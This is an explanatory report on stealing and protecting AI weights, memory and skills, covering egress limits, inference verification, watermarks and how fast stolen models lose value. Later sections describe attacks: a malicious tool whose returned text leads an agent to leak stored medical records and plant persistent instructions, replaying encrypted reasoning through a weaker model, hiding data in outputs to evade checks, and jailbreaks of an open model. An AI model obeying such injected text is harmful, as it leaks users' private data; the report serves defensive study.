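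So if the company is using reinforcement learning, most weights in a patchwork copy would be right whatever day the thief took them. The rest would have values they held at some point during the theft. Such a copy would probably still work as a language model. Developers do something similar when they average several checkpoints from the same training run, and the average usually works well. That is only indirect evidence, because averaging blends the checkpoints' values for every weight, whereas a patchwork switches abruptly from one date to another between layers.

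The thief would also have to repair the copy after compressing it, and compression probably does more damage than mixing weights from different dates. Suppose each of the 900 updates moved a weight by 0.000003, always in the same direction. The weight would end up 0.0027 from where it started, less than 15% of a typical size of 0.02. If weights are spread like independent draws from a bell curve, storing them in 1.15 bits each causes a typical error of at least 45% of their spread, and Qwen2-1.5B recovered from compression that severe. The comparison is rough because a real update may include many steps, and because compression errors are more or less random, whereas learned changes work together. But it suggests that slow learning alone would not ruin the stolen copy.

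The copy might still lack what the model had most recently learned. Changing 14% of the weights in DeepSeek-R1-Zero was enough to turn a base model into one that reasons through problems, and Mukherjee and colleagues found such changes spread over nearly every layer. A thief with a mixture of old and new layers would have only some of the changes, and the percentages don't show whether half the changes would give half the skill or none of it. This hardly matters to someone who wants a capable general model, but it matters a lot to a rival who wants the company's latest improvement.

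A thief may also be able to avoid mixing pieces from different dates. If the attacker can hide a frozen copy somewhere on the company's network, every piece comes from the same version however long the transfer takes, which is one more reason to search for stray copies, as RAND advised. An attacker can also avoid the problem by working quickly. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen et al., 2025) describes an attacker who compromises 10,000 servers that all hold the same checkpoint and takes a ten-thousandth of the weights from each. The theft could be over before anyone responds, or before the next update.

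Replacing the model with one trained separately would set back a slow thief most. The new weights don't correspond to the old ones in any useful way, so a thief who has copied half of the old weights has to start again or settle for half of a retired model. Companies were already replacing their models this way when every release was a fixed file.

### Stealing only the update

A thief doesn't need to steal the whole model if most of it is public. For example, Cursor trained Composer 2.5 from Kimi K2.5, which anyone can download, so a thief would only need the difference between the two checkpoints, which is what Cursor's training added.

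When that difference is an adapter, its size offers almost no protection. The 105-megabyte adapter from the earlier example contains 8.4 × 10⁸ bits. The attacker with 200,000 fake accounts could extract it uncompressed in just over four hours, while an attacker with 1,000 accounts would need 35 days.

An update to the full set of weights is larger, and how much larger depends on the training. Reinforcement learning changed 14% of DeepSeek-R1-Zero's weights. If it changed the same share of a trillion-weight model, the changed values and their positions would take up roughly 370 gigabytes, less than a fifth of the full checkpoint. Composer also went through further pretraining, which probably changed most of its weights, so the difference from Kimi K2.5 may be nearly as big as the model. But a thief who already has any Composer checkpoint might need to steal only a small update to get each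 later one.

Engineers have good reasons to make these additions small. In large-scale reinforcement learning, one group of machines trains the model while another uses it to produce practice answers, and the second group constantly needs fresh weights. Miahi and Belilovsky's software sends only the weights whose BF16 values changed. For a model with 7 billion weights, this reduces each transfer from 14 gigabytes to 140 megabytes, and the receiving machines reconstruct the new checkpoint exactly. They tested it over the public internet. *SparseRL-Sync* (2026) also reports that about 99% of weights are unchanged, which reduces the data sent by a factor of about 100. *AReaL-DTE* (2026) lists several other systems that use the same idea, including one that sends the changes over wide-area networks.

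At the same ratio, a patch for a trillion-weight model would be about 21 gigabytes. A thief with one stolen checkpoint could keep it up to date by intercepting patches, if the patches were unencrypted or the thief had the key.

Missing a patch would not necessarily ruin a thief's copy. Suppose a weight goes from 5 to 7 and later to 8. If the patches contain differences, a thief who misses the first one adds 1 to 5 and gets 6, and every later value will also be wrong by 2. Miahi and Belilovsky's patches contain the new values themselves, so the thief's copy is wrong only until the weight next changes. This design makes the system more reliable for its owner, but it would also help a thief recover from missed patches.

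Two successive checkpoints might also reveal something about the data the model learned from in between. A thief could run the same text through both and look for passages that the newer one predicts much better. If the older checkpoint gives a particular supplier's discount a very low probability and the newer one completes the sentence correctly, the discount was probably in the newer training data. For a firm that trains on its own records, the pair could then be more sensitive than either checkpoint alone.

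The list of which weights changed is likely to reveal less about the training data than the new values do. Mukherjee and colleagues found that training runs with different data, and even with different algorithms, changed far more of the same weights than chance would predict. Two runs that differed only in their random seed shared about 60% of their changed weights, compared with the 37% expected by chance. Which weights change therefore seems to depend a good deal on the base model.

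### Limiting what can leave

An egress limit restricts how much data can leave a data centre. If only 10 gigabytes leave over the network, nobody can have stolen more than 10 gigabytes that way, however clever the attack. The draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) would build the limit into the hardware. It puts the weights in an isolated enclave within a single building, with a physical cap on outgoing bandwidth that should hold even if every other defence fails. Anything too big for the cap has to leave on encrypted physical media.

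That rule is awkward for a model that keeps training. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that it may make training across several sites infeasible, and they speculatively suggest exchanging training results on physical media once a day instead. Sparse patches might help, because they could fit under a cap that a full checkpoint would exceed. But the cap protects the weights only because they are much larger than anything the company needs to send out, so it would not stop a thief from sending a patch that fits under it.

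Companies can tighten the limit by compressing the model's answers. Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026) use a smaller language model to predict the text in *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*, so the server transmits only what the smaller model would have got wrong. This reduced ordinary chat responses to 18% of their size, and to 9% when the researchers adapted the smaller model to the topic. When they asked the large model for a shorter answer and compressed it, the output fell to about 3%. In the theft formula, cutting E to a tenth lengthens the theft from 188 days to more than five years, if the thief can still use only a tenth of the outgoing bits.

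Their most extreme method sends only ten bits. Claude Haiku, a small model, drafts an answer and asks ten yes-or-no questions about it, which the much stronger Claude Opus answers. Haiku then revises the draft. Depending on the benchmark, this fixed between 7% and 72% of the problems that Haiku had failed and Opus could solve. These figures overstate how much Opus's greater ability helped. Haiku did nearly as well on most of the tests when it answered its own questions, and in the main experiment Opus was given the correct answer. The method is interesting as a way to run a dangerous model behind a very narrow connection, but it is far from replacing normal access. Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues also point out that a thief could use the same techniques to get more out of every bit.

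### Checking the answers for hidden data

Inference verification checks a model's answers for stolen data hidden in them. The software running the model picks each token using random numbers generated from a starting value called the seed, so anyone with the same model, input and seed should get almost exactly the same text. The scheme by Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues logs all three with the answer, and a separate trusted server recomputes a random sample. An attacker who hides data in an answer has to change some of its tokens, and those changes show up as mismatches.

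The match is never perfect, because processors round numbers slightly differently depending on what else they are doing. In the experiments, this left about 2% of positions with more than one plausible token. An attacker can still hide data there, but a choice between two acceptable tokens carries only one bit. On a model with 30 billion weights, the researchers calculated that less than 0.5% of the information in the output could carry hidden data, while the checker wrongly flagged under 1% of tokens. A theft that would have taken a day would take more than 200 days. Brown and colleagues assumed 10%, and using 0.5% instead would lengthen their estimate from 188 days to about ten years. Checking an answer also takes less computing time than writing it, since the server can process the finished answer in one pass instead of token by token.

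The guarantee depends on demanding conditions. The attacker must be unable to tamper with the logs or the checking server, and must have no other way to get data out, such as through a developer's laptop. The scheme also only detects hidden data, so someone still has to decide whether to block the answer, slow down the account or investigate the server.

A model that keeps changing makes its answers harder to check, because the server has to use the exact version that produced each answer. With a new trillion-weight checkpoint every five hours, a company would have to finish its checks before the next update or store about 10 terabytes of old checkpoints a day. It could store patches instead, but then it would have more sensitive files to guard. A model that updated its weights after every conversation would be even harder to check, because the server would have to repeat the weight updates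 as well as the answer. Small rounding differences in those updates might grow until legitimate answers looked suspicious.

### Hiding the weights in memory

Egress limits and inference verification both apply to the company's outgoing traffic, but a thief who can reach the hardware may be able to read the weights directly out of a processor's memory, for instance from another machine in a rented data centre. The software normally stores weights in long continuous blocks and in a predictable order, which makes a raw copy of the memory easy to interpret. *CloakLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026) presents software that breaks up this pattern by loading the layers in random order and scattering them across the memory. It also fills the connection between the processor and its host computer with dummy traffic.

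In a model with 8 billion weights, the software reduced the share of memory ranges stored in continuous blocks from 91% to 2%. Without it, the researchers reconstructed up to 11 gigabytes of a model from copied memory in about eight hours, but with it they could not reconstruct even 64 megabytes in that time. The dummy traffic increased the time needed to copy 48 gigabytes from 45 seconds to over eight minutes. That is still short, so most of the protection comes from the scattering. Rearranging the memory takes about 1.5 seconds per processor, and doing it once every 1,000 steps of text generation had a negligible effect on speed.

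CloakLM doesn't protect against an attacker who controls the host computer, because that attacker can find out where everything is. It is also designed for fixed checkpoints. Jain and colleagues leave training for future work, arguing that weights in training are short-lived and stay on closely managed machines. A system that learns while it serves customers doesn't fit this division between training and deployment. CloakLM shuffles the order of the layers once, at start-up, because that is normally the only time the full weights are sent from the host to the processor. With a new checkpoint every five hours, they would be sent nearly five times a day, and CloakLM would have to shuffle the layers each time.

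### Dating a stolen copy

If the theft succeeds anyway, a watermark can help the company find out when and where it happened. Brown and colleagues made tiny changes to selected weights in one layer to encode a 128-bit message giving the time and the server. Adding the mark took a tenth of a second. After fine-tuning the model on 1.2 million tokens, as a thief might, they could still read the message without error. They considered this the most attractive of the three defences they tried, because it adds little overhead and works reasonably well.

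Watermarks could be especially useful for a model that changes often. If a company marked every layer of every checkpoint with its date, a copy pieced together from several checkpoints would contain a different date for each stage of the theft, so investigators could see when it began and how long it went on. Tests don't yet show that the marks would survive long enough for this. Brown and colleagues marked only one layer and did not deliberately try to remove the mark. In their compression experiment, the thief retrains the stolen model on a billion tokens, about 800 times as many as the watermark had to survive.

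## How quickly does a stolen copy lose its value?

A stolen model works for as long as the thief can afford to run it, but it may lose its value to the thief sooner. A rival company that steals it to get ahead of competitors loses that lead when they catch up. For a thief who wants to put the purchasing agent to work, the copy becomes less useful as suppliers change their prices and its information goes out of date. For a criminal who wants to break into other people's computers, a year-old model may be almost as useful as a new one.

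Competitive value is the easiest of these to estimate, because some companies release open-weight models, which anyone can download. Once an open-weight model is as good as the stolen one, the thief has no advantage over people who stole nothing. Stolen weights therefore keep their competitive value for roughly as long as open-weight models take to catch up with closed ones, which companies keep on their own servers.

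### The three-month gap

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the gap between open and closed models with an index that puts models from different years on one scale. For each major open model, Raschka counted the days between its release and that of the first publicly available closed model with an equal or higher score. The weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, the leading open model, came out on 4 November 2026, 64 days after Claude Fable 5.1 reached the same level. Other well-known open models were between 71 and 175 days behind at release. By 3 December, Kimi's gap had grown to 93 days because no better open model had come out in the 29 days since.

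The 64-day figure is the better guide to a past theft, because a thief who copied Fable 5.1 on the day it came out would have had 64 days before everyone else could download something as good. The 93-day figure gives a rough idea of what to expect from a theft today if open models keep up their pace, but they may not. Claude Fable 5.2, the best closed model in Raschka's comparison, scored 368 against Kimi's 337, and nobody knows when an open model will match it.

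Suppose L is the gap in days, A is the model's age when the theft begins, and T is the number of days the transfer takes. The thief's remaining lead is then

lead = L − A − T

For a model released today, A is zero, and this example assumes a gap of 93 days. Brown and colleagues estimate that hiding a heavily compressed model in the answers of a text service takes 188 days, so the thief would finish about three months after free models had caught up. If the service also produces images, the same theft takes just under four days and leaves a lead of 89 days. The real lead might be shorter, since heavy compression can make the copy worse than the original.

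The value of A can also be negative, because companies have models before they release them. Raschka notes that private models may have reached these scores earlier. A thief who needed four days to steal a model, two months before its release, would have about 149 days before a free model caught up. An unreleased model is therefore a more attractive target than one already on sale.

The gap also depends on the test. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, lists several estimates in *Open-weight models*, including about three months in October 2025, an average of four months in May 2026, and about seven months on a test of reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly. An older comparison, *How far behind are open models?*, used 17 benchmarks and found a gap of four to six months on public ones but eight to ten months on private ones. This may be because developers can tune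 their models, deliberately or not, to public tests.

The gap between open and closed models may also be larger on real work. In *The Epoch Brief*, Mantell and Stewart (2026) describe an experiment in which six models attempted 11 tasks from Epoch AI's own work. The closed models did best on well-defined tasks such as coding and data analysis, while the open ones struggled even with those. No model reliably met Epoch AI's standards, and 11 tasks are too few to estimate the size of the gap. But a thief who wants a model for difficult office work might keep a lead for longer than 93 days.

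A lead is also worth less as it becomes cheaper to match. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reports that better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a fixed level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. If that rate still held, a model that cost $100 million in computing to train at the start of a 188-day theft would cost just under $60 million to match by the end. The stolen copy would still save the thief that money, even if it no longer gave anyone a lead.

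### Security with an expiry date

*Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025) includes a shelf life in its definition of security. Weights count as secure against a given class of attacker if the company has a 95% chance of stopping that attacker from stealing them in under two months, so a slower theft doesn't count as a failure. Limiting outgoing data to 33 gigabytes a day would be just enough to make the theft of a two-terabyte file take two months. If the thief can compress the file to 1/32 of its size, the limit must drop to about one gigabyte a day.

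For research secrets, such as a new training method, Dean's time limit is even shorter. The definition covers only the ten most useful kilobytes from the past month, and the company must keep an attacker from getting more than one of them. This makes sense in a forecast where AI research moves very fast, but it would be a poor definition for a company whose main worry is misuse, because a stolen model could do as much damage two months and a day after release as before.

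In *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer* (2025), Brundage partly accepts a version of the objection that it is odd to spend heavily on guarding a model that will be ordinary within months. Brundage thought that no company was more than a few months ahead of its nearest competitor in large language models, and that protecting most research secrets would cost too much. But Brundage also thought that some weights would always be worth protecting very well, because they cost billions of dollars or because the training data were very sensitive. A stolen copy of an expensive model may lose its value fairly quickly, but time reduces the value much less if the model has learned a firm's private records.

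### Why old models can still do harm

The gap between open and closed models in hacking ability is probably longer than three months. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* bases the estimate in its title on Epoch AI's index of cyber ability. GLM-5.3, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored 160, according to Mantell and Stewart. That is between the scores of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 from March 2026 (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162). The best closed models had reached 171 by October. Some of these scores come from only a few tests.

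Epoch AI counted back from October, but Z.ai had released GLM-5.3 in August. Counting from its release would make the gap four or five months. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) in July 2026, also compares release dates and gives a consistent range of four to seven months. AISI gave models 70 short tasks, such as finding and exploiting a flaw in a program, and the best open model did about as well as closed models from four months earlier. In simulated attacks on whole networks, one of which would take a human expert about 20 hours, the same model was nearly seven months behind. AISI considers the network results weaker evidence because it had only a few networks to test on.

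On the longer estimates, a thief who needs 188 days to copy a model out finishes at about the time a free one catches up. A thief who finishes in four days has close to half a year in which few other attackers have anything comparable. Defenders can use the same period to prepare. When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it gave access to selected defenders, who found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a head start before attackers had similar models. A quick theft in April would have removed most of that head start.

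Free models eventually caught up, and the ability was still dangerous when they did. Fasano and colleagues at Anthropic tested GLM-5.3 five months after the Mythos announcement. Simple tricks got past its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, and the researchers concluded that the model significantly increased what attackers could do. Anthropic competes with GLM-5.3's developer, Z.ai, so it has a commercial reason to draw attention to the risk, but Epoch AI's researchers also got worrying results from the same model.

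Mozilla publishes the corrected code for security flaws in Firefox some time before users receive the update. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes how GLM-5.3 used this code to identify the flaws and build attacks on six recent releases of the browser, for about $1,000 of computing each. Loading a web page was enough to let the attacker read files on the user's computer.

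The model was well behind the best closed models at the time, but this made no difference to the users. It also didn't need up-to-date knowledge of Firefox, because each new fix gave it a new target. An old stolen model could be used the same way as long as software makers publish fixes before sending them out as updates. Faster updates would stop this particular attack, and defenders with newer models may find many flaws before an attacker does. So harmful ability loses some of its value over time, but only if defenders take steps like these.

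These results cover a delay of months, so saying that a stolen model will still be dangerous in five years is an extrapolation. The extrapolation seems more reliable where defenders can't simply issue an update. Many hospitals and factories run equipment that nobody has updated for years, so an old model would face much the same defences there as on the day of the theft.

Once an equally capable free model exists, the original theft adds little further danger, because a criminal could download the free one instead. Stolen weights do the most extra harm in the months before that, and the harm may be permanent.

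### Must the thief come back?

If the original keeps learning, a stolen copy falls behind within a day instead of at the next release. The owner's system learns from users' corrections and from the results of its work, but a copy on the thief's server receives neither. To keep the copy current, the thief has to steal from the owner again. If each theft carries a 10% risk of detection, the chance of going undetected falls from 90% for one theft to about 35% for ten.

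The argument is stronger if experience with users becomes a major source of ability. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) suggests that closed labs could pull ahead of open models in one technical area, potentially by training directly on user feedback. A thief would then need the users as well as the weights. So far the losses look modest. Cursor reported improvements of mostly a few per cent from its five-hour loop, and a thief with a slightly older Composer checkpoint would hardly notice the difference. New releases have made stolen copies outdated much faster than learning between releases has.

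A thief can also train the copy further. Much of today's training uses tasks that software can check automatically, such as writing a program that passes a set of tests, and this kind of training doesn't require customers. The thief does need computing power, suitable tasks and people who know how to train a large model. A government or a rival lab would have all of these, but a small criminal group might have none.

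A thief with enough work for the stolen model could keep training it on that work. A state agency, for example, might give the copy to several thousand employees and train it on their corrections. The copy would gradually become worse than the original at serving the owner's customers, but more useful to the agency. A commercial thief would find this harder, because a company can't easily attract millions of users to a stolen model without somebody recognising it.

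An attacker who stays inside the owner's network doesn't have to break in again for each new model. On RAND's scale of attackers, as Dean summarises it, operations by leading state hacking groups can last a year, and those by the most capable states can last several years. One year is nearly four times the 93-day gap, so an attacker who stayed that long could take each important new model as it appeared, though each day inside adds to the risk of discovery.

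How easily a thief can keep a stolen copy up to date depends on where the system stores what it learns. A patch for a trillion-weight model might be 21 gigabytes. At 600 megabytes a day, the rate for the text service, one patch would take 35 days to copy out, and a company that makes a patch every five hours would have produced 168 more by then. A thief on such a slow connection can't follow every update and would do better to wait for an important one. But an agent that writes 10,000 tokens of notes a day produces only about 40 kilobytes, which an intruder could copy every day. Continual learning therefore gives some protection against a single theft, but very little against a patient intruder if the lessons are stored as text.

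### The theft in *AI 2027*

*AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, includes the theft of a continuously trained model from OpenBrain, a fictional leading American company. In mid-2026, Chinese intelligence believes it may get only one chance to steal OpenBrain's weights, since the company would detect the theft and tighten its security. It could steal the current model, Agent-1, or wait for a better one and risk being unable to steal it.

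In January 2027 OpenBrain is training Agent-2 almost continuously, updating its weights every day with data that the previous day's version generated. China steals Agent-2 in February. By March OpenBrain has a substantially better model, Agent-3, so the stolen copy is a generation behind within weeks.

The theft still helps DeepCent, the leading Chinese company. By August it has deployed the stolen model, trained it further, and is two months behind OpenBrain. Dean, in a supplement to the scenario, puts the gap before the theft at about six months. DeepCent is progressing at half OpenBrain's pace, which the scenario attributes mainly to a shortage of computing power. DeepCent has 10% of the world's supply, compared with OpenBrain's 20%. The scenario does not mention the missing daily updates as a cause.

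Two months is a large gap in this story because AI is doing much of the research. In August, OpenBrain's algorithmic progress is 25 times as fast as it would be without its models, and DeepCent's is 10 times as fast. OpenBrain's lead therefore grows by about 15 months of ordinary progress each month. So a gap measured in days, like Raschka's, can stay the same while the stolen copy falls further behind in ability.

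The single theft is not enough for DeepCent. American security has improved, the last Chinese spy has been caught, and DeepCent expects to have to train its own models from then on. Some Chinese officials want to try stealing the weights again, perhaps by getting into a data centre in person. The scenario somewhat supports the argument that a thief must return, and the hope that a second theft will be harder. But it is fiction, and its dates and multipliers are its writers' guesses from early 2025.

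### Which parts go stale first

A system that learns through notes and tools has parts that lose value at very different rates. In the table, only the entry for the base weights' lead is based on measurements, and the others are based on reasoning about how such systems work.

| Stolen part | What makes it stale | Likely useful life | What may remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credentials and open sessions | The owner revokes them, or they expire | Minutes to months | Anything the thief copied or changed in the meantime |
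| Notes about a codebase | Programmers change the code | Weeks to months | Reasons for old decisions, and flaws nobody has fixed |
| Notes about suppliers or customers | Prices, contracts and staff change | Weeks to years | Private and commercially sensitive history |
| Skills | The tools they use change, or models no longer need the help | Months to years | General methods |
| Harness | Newer models need different support | Months | Useful design ideas |
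| Adapter | Better models replace its base model | As long as the thief wants to use that base | The specialised behaviour, with the old base |
| Base weights | Better models become free | A lead of roughly two to six months | The ability itself |

Credentials are the only part of a stolen copy that the owner can make worthless at will, and only after noticing the theft. Automatic expiry helps when nobody notices. If a system replaces its access keys every 24 hours, a key stolen at a random moment works for 12 hours on average. That is enough time to download a supplier database, which the thief keeps after the key is replaced.

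Notes lose their value at different rates. To illustrate with invented rates, suppose 5% of the purchasing agent's notes become false each month. After six months, about 74% (0.95⁶) are still true. But if a typical order depends on five notes, and they go out of date independently, the chance that all five are still true is only about 21%. If 20% became false each month, about a quarter of the notes would still be true after six months, and hardly any order would have all five right. Notes from a firm that buys paper from the same two suppliers every year would stay true much longer than notes from a start-up that rewrites its software every week.

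The owner's agent has an advantage because it keeps using its notes. When a supplier rejects an order, the agent learns that the price list has changed and can correct the file. The thief's agent places no orders with that supplier, so it may keep treating the old price as correct. Asawa and colleagues found that outdated beliefs could make an agent perform worse than one with no memory. A thief could therefore have notes that look complete but no easy way to find out which ones to delete.

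Fraud and blackmail may depend less on up-to-date information. A note on who approved a questionable payment last March is just as damaging a year later, and an old organisation chart can still help someone write a convincing message to the accounts department. The notes may therefore still work well for deceiving purchasing staff after losing most of their value for purchasing itself.

General skills should last longer than notes or credentials. A procedure for checking an invoice against a delivery record will work for years at almost any firm, although a script inside it may fail as soon as the accounting software changes. A thief with a capable coding model could probably repair the script. Skills can also become obsolete when a newer model can do the job without instructions.

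World knowledge in the weights also goes out of date, but a thief can make up for much of that by giving the model a search engine. A search engine can't update the private knowledge in stolen notes, but the thief can use newer models to read them. Each new open-weight model may understand the same files more fully and be better at working out which statements are likely to be out of date. If enough of the notes are still true, files stolen in May could become more useful by December.

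## What does a thief gain by taking memory and skills without the weights?

The value of an agent's notes or skills to a thief depends heavily on the model that reads them. Lyu, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured this for skills in *From Service Access to Capability Theft*. With the same skills, an agent running OpenAI's GPT-5.5 passed 80.44% of their tests, while a weaker agent running a 35-billion-weight Qwen model that anyone can download passed 30.64%. The weaker agent had passed 21.13% without them, so the skills added only about 9.5 percentage points.

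### Same instructions, different results

Lyu and colleagues describe an agent as a model, a harness, a set of tools and the environment in which it runs. Its capability at a kind of task is the share of such tasks it can be expected to complete with a given set of skills. A checking program marks each attempt as a pass or a fail, and the score is an average over many tasks and repeated attempts, because an agent may fail on Tuesday at something it managed on Monday. If C(A, K) is the capability of agent A with skills K, the skill execution gap is the difference that remains when both agents have the same skills:

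gap = C(strong agent, K) − C(weak agent, K) = 80.44 − 30.64 = 49.8 percentage points

One test shows where the gap comes from. The agent had to measure how two economic series move together over the business cycle, and the skill listed the main steps, such as cleaning the data and adjusting for inflation. But the source tables gave each year only once and left it blank in the rows for later quarters. The stronger agent filled in the missing years and checked that the dates matched. The weaker one put figures in the wrong years, which made every later step wrong. A skill written for a capable agent can leave out such details.

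The skills were easy to obtain. When Lyu and colleagues asked the stronger agents for their skills through the normal interface, the agents returned text that closely matched the original files. They report that these agents averaged 76.10% with either the extracted or the original skills. Separate runs are unlikely to agree to a hundredth of a point, so the researchers may have used one set of scores for both, but the close match in the text is enough to show that the skills leaked.

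### Learning from one successful run

The researchers then tried to close the gap without changing the weaker agent's model, harness or tools. Their attacker is an ordinary customer who gives the stronger agent one task and keeps whatever the service displays, such as tool calls, intermediate files and test results. The attacker's own agent attempts the same task several times and fails. Another model compares the failures with the successful run, identifies the missing steps that mattered, and writes them into the skills as explicit instructions. In the business-cycle example, the rewritten skill tells the agent to carry each year down to the blank rows and check that every year has four quarters.

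Lyu and colleagues tested this on 20 families of tasks, including filling in court forms, comparing a PDF with a spreadsheet and controlling a heating system. Each family had 30 versions of one task. The attacker used one version to rewrite the skills, and the researchers tested the result on the other 29, running each three times. With copied skills alone, the Qwen agent passed 30.64% and a second weak agent, running Google's Gemma 4-31B, passed 35.59%. The table shows the results after rewriting.

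| Model in the stronger agent | Stronger agent | Qwen with rewritten skills | Gemma with rewritten skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 75.82% | 75.16% | 78.29% |
| GPT-5.5 | 80.44% | 72.80% | 70.77% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 78.51% | 80.16% | 83.72% |
| MiniMax M3 | 69.61% | 71.94% | 73.91% |

To express this as a share of the stronger agent's advantage, Lyu and colleagues start from the weaker agent's score with no skills. For Qwen and GPT-5.5, the share recovered is

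(72.80 − 21.13) ÷ (80.44 − 21.13) = 87%

Across the eight pairs, the copy's result ranged from 85% to 108% of the original's. The copy did better in five pairs, which is less surprising given that the stronger agents were still using the original skills, while the weak ones had a detailed checklist for the job.

The attack also took little time and money. On average, each family required one query to the stronger agent, about an hour, and $6.32 in fees for the model that did the rewriting. The fees for all 20 families came to less than $130. The rewritten skills still worked when the researchers moved them to another harness and another model. On five families, the pass rate was 79.07% in the original set-up and 83.33% with both replaced.

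A weak model gained little from copying the skills, but it gained most of the advantage from watching the stronger agent use them once, without access to the weights or any private memory.

### How much the attacker really took

Lyu and colleagues tested a narrow set of tasks from SkillsBench, a public benchmark. They chose only tasks that the stronger agent passed and the weaker one failed even with the same skills. This guaranteed a large gap at the start, so the 30.64% is a poor guide to how well stolen skills would work on a typical job. The 29 test versions also kept the same procedure and changed details such as names, figures and the order of rows. The results show that a weak agent can learn to repeat one job with different inputs, but not that it could handle a related job that needs a different procedure.

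Some of the improvement also came from ordinary debugging. On five especially hard families, Qwen passed 7.01% of tests with no skills. The pass rate rose to 43.28% when the rewriting model was given only Qwen's failed attempts, and to 71.27% when it was also given the stronger agent's successful run. So more than half of the gain didn't require a successful run, although the attacker presumably still started from the extracted skills. The rewriting model, GPT-5.6 Sol, passed only 28.29% of these tests by itself, so it wasn't simply supplying the answers. Two other rewriting models gave similar results.

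A thief might not need the rewriting. One of the stronger agents in the table ran on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and DeepSeek usually publishes its models' weights. Anyone with enough hardware to run a model that good could load the copied skills into it and expect close to 78%. The skill execution gap mostly protects against thieves with weak models, and it will shrink as free models get better.

For the purchasing agent, this makes some work much easier to copy than the rest. Checking an invoice against a delivery record is repetitive and has a clear right answer, so a rival could probably learn it from one run. Negotiating a discount is much less like the tasks in the experiment. The rewritten skills also wouldn't contain what the agent has learned about particular suppliers, because Lyu and colleagues' attacker never saw the agent's private memory.

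The agent's owner can make the copying harder by showing customers less of each run. On five families, removing the intermediate details reduced the copy's pass rate from 79.07% to 68.21%. Three defences meant to keep the skill files secret lowered it less, to between 70.84% and 74.12%. Lyu and colleagues suggest showing ordinary users the overall progress and results, and reserving the fine detail for authorised audits. But customers use that detail to find out what an agent did with their files, and a firm may not want to request an audit every time an order goes wrong.

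### Getting an agent to hand over its memory

The simplest way to extract an agent's memory is to ask for it. In earlier experiments, an attacker opened an account on a system that kept every user's memories in one store, then asked questions that brought up other people's records. Services such as ChatGPT now tie memories to each user's account, so an attacker's questions bring up only the attacker's own records.

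Gao, Chen and colleagues (*Isolated but Exposed*, 2026) got around the separation between accounts by attacking through a tool. Agents often include remembered details when they call an outside service. For example, an agent booking a medical appointment may send the patient's health conditions to the clinic's software without asking. A malicious tool can exploit this by returning text that the agent mistakes for instructions, making it look up more memories and send them with its next call. Separating accounts doesn't prevent this, because the agent is working for the right user throughout.

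The researchers tested the attack on agents they ran locally, with a memory of 200 records taken from medical consultations. After users had called the malicious tool 200 times, the attack had extracted 80.0% of the records from an agent running GPT-5-mini. The older methods, adapted to work through a tool, extracted between 3.0% and 30.0%. The attack extracted 75.5% and 69.0% from agents running two other models. It still extracted 55.0% when the memory system filtered what it retrieved and summarised what it stored.

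Few real users would call the same dubious tool 200 times. With only 20 calls, the attack still extracted 47.0% of the records (94) by leaving instructions in the agent's memory that restarted the extraction in later conversations. Gao and colleagues also found that when many people use the same service, the attacker can use the log-in system to match the stolen records to named users.

These percentages depend on the size of the memory. In the main test, each call to the tool led to five rounds of extraction, and each round retrieved three records. That makes about 3,000 records over 200 calls, counting repeats, so most of a 10,000-record memory would not have been extracted. The share extracted also rose with the number of records retrieved per search, from about 60% with two to 90.5% with six, so a setting meant to give the agent more context also lets a thief extract more of its memory.

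The attack was fairly noticeable in this test, since users got a proper answer only 61.5% of the time and somebody would probably have complained. But limits on outgoing data would not prevent the loss of 160 short records. The owner also can't simply block the connection, because the agent has a legitimate reason to send data to its tools.

A thief can steal an agent's memory without tricking the agent if the memory is kept in plain files on an employee's laptop. Criminals already use malware that collects browser passwords and session cookies in bulk, and the same kind of program can copy an agent's folder. The notes and credentials in that folder may be more useful together than separately. A thief would learn from the purchasing agent's notes which supplier the firm pays most and who approves the payments, and might be able to get into the order system with a saved credential.

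### Notes that the customer can't read

AI companies encrypt some of an agent's state even though the customer stores it. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google hide this text from customers who use the models through an API, the interface for other software. The customer gets an encrypted block instead, which they can't read but can send back with the next request so that the model can continue its reasoning. OpenAI also encrypts compactions, the summaries that replace long conversations.

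The companies hide the reasoning partly to prevent distillation, the training of one model on another's output. The reasoning contains wrong turns and corrections that the final answer leaves out. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, published in November 2026, also presents protecting exact reasoning as a matter of cyber safety. *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (O'Shei, 2026) reports that OpenAI trained student models on coding and defensive security work, and that those given the exact reasoning did better than those given summaries.

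The encryption could be bypassed because the company's own server decrypts the block for whichever model receives it. In August 2026 a group led by the ELLIS Institute Tübingen reported that an attacker could send a block from a strong model to a weaker one from the same company and trick the weaker model into repeating it. The blocks could be "replayed across sessions, users, and models", according to the abstract quoted by Willison (2026). The attack worked against all three companies.

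The security company Snyk contributed to the research, and its *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* describes a consequence for customers. Agents' logs contain these blocks, and the hidden reasoning may include passwords and personal data. A firm that thought the blocks were unreadable might not have guarded its logs very carefully.

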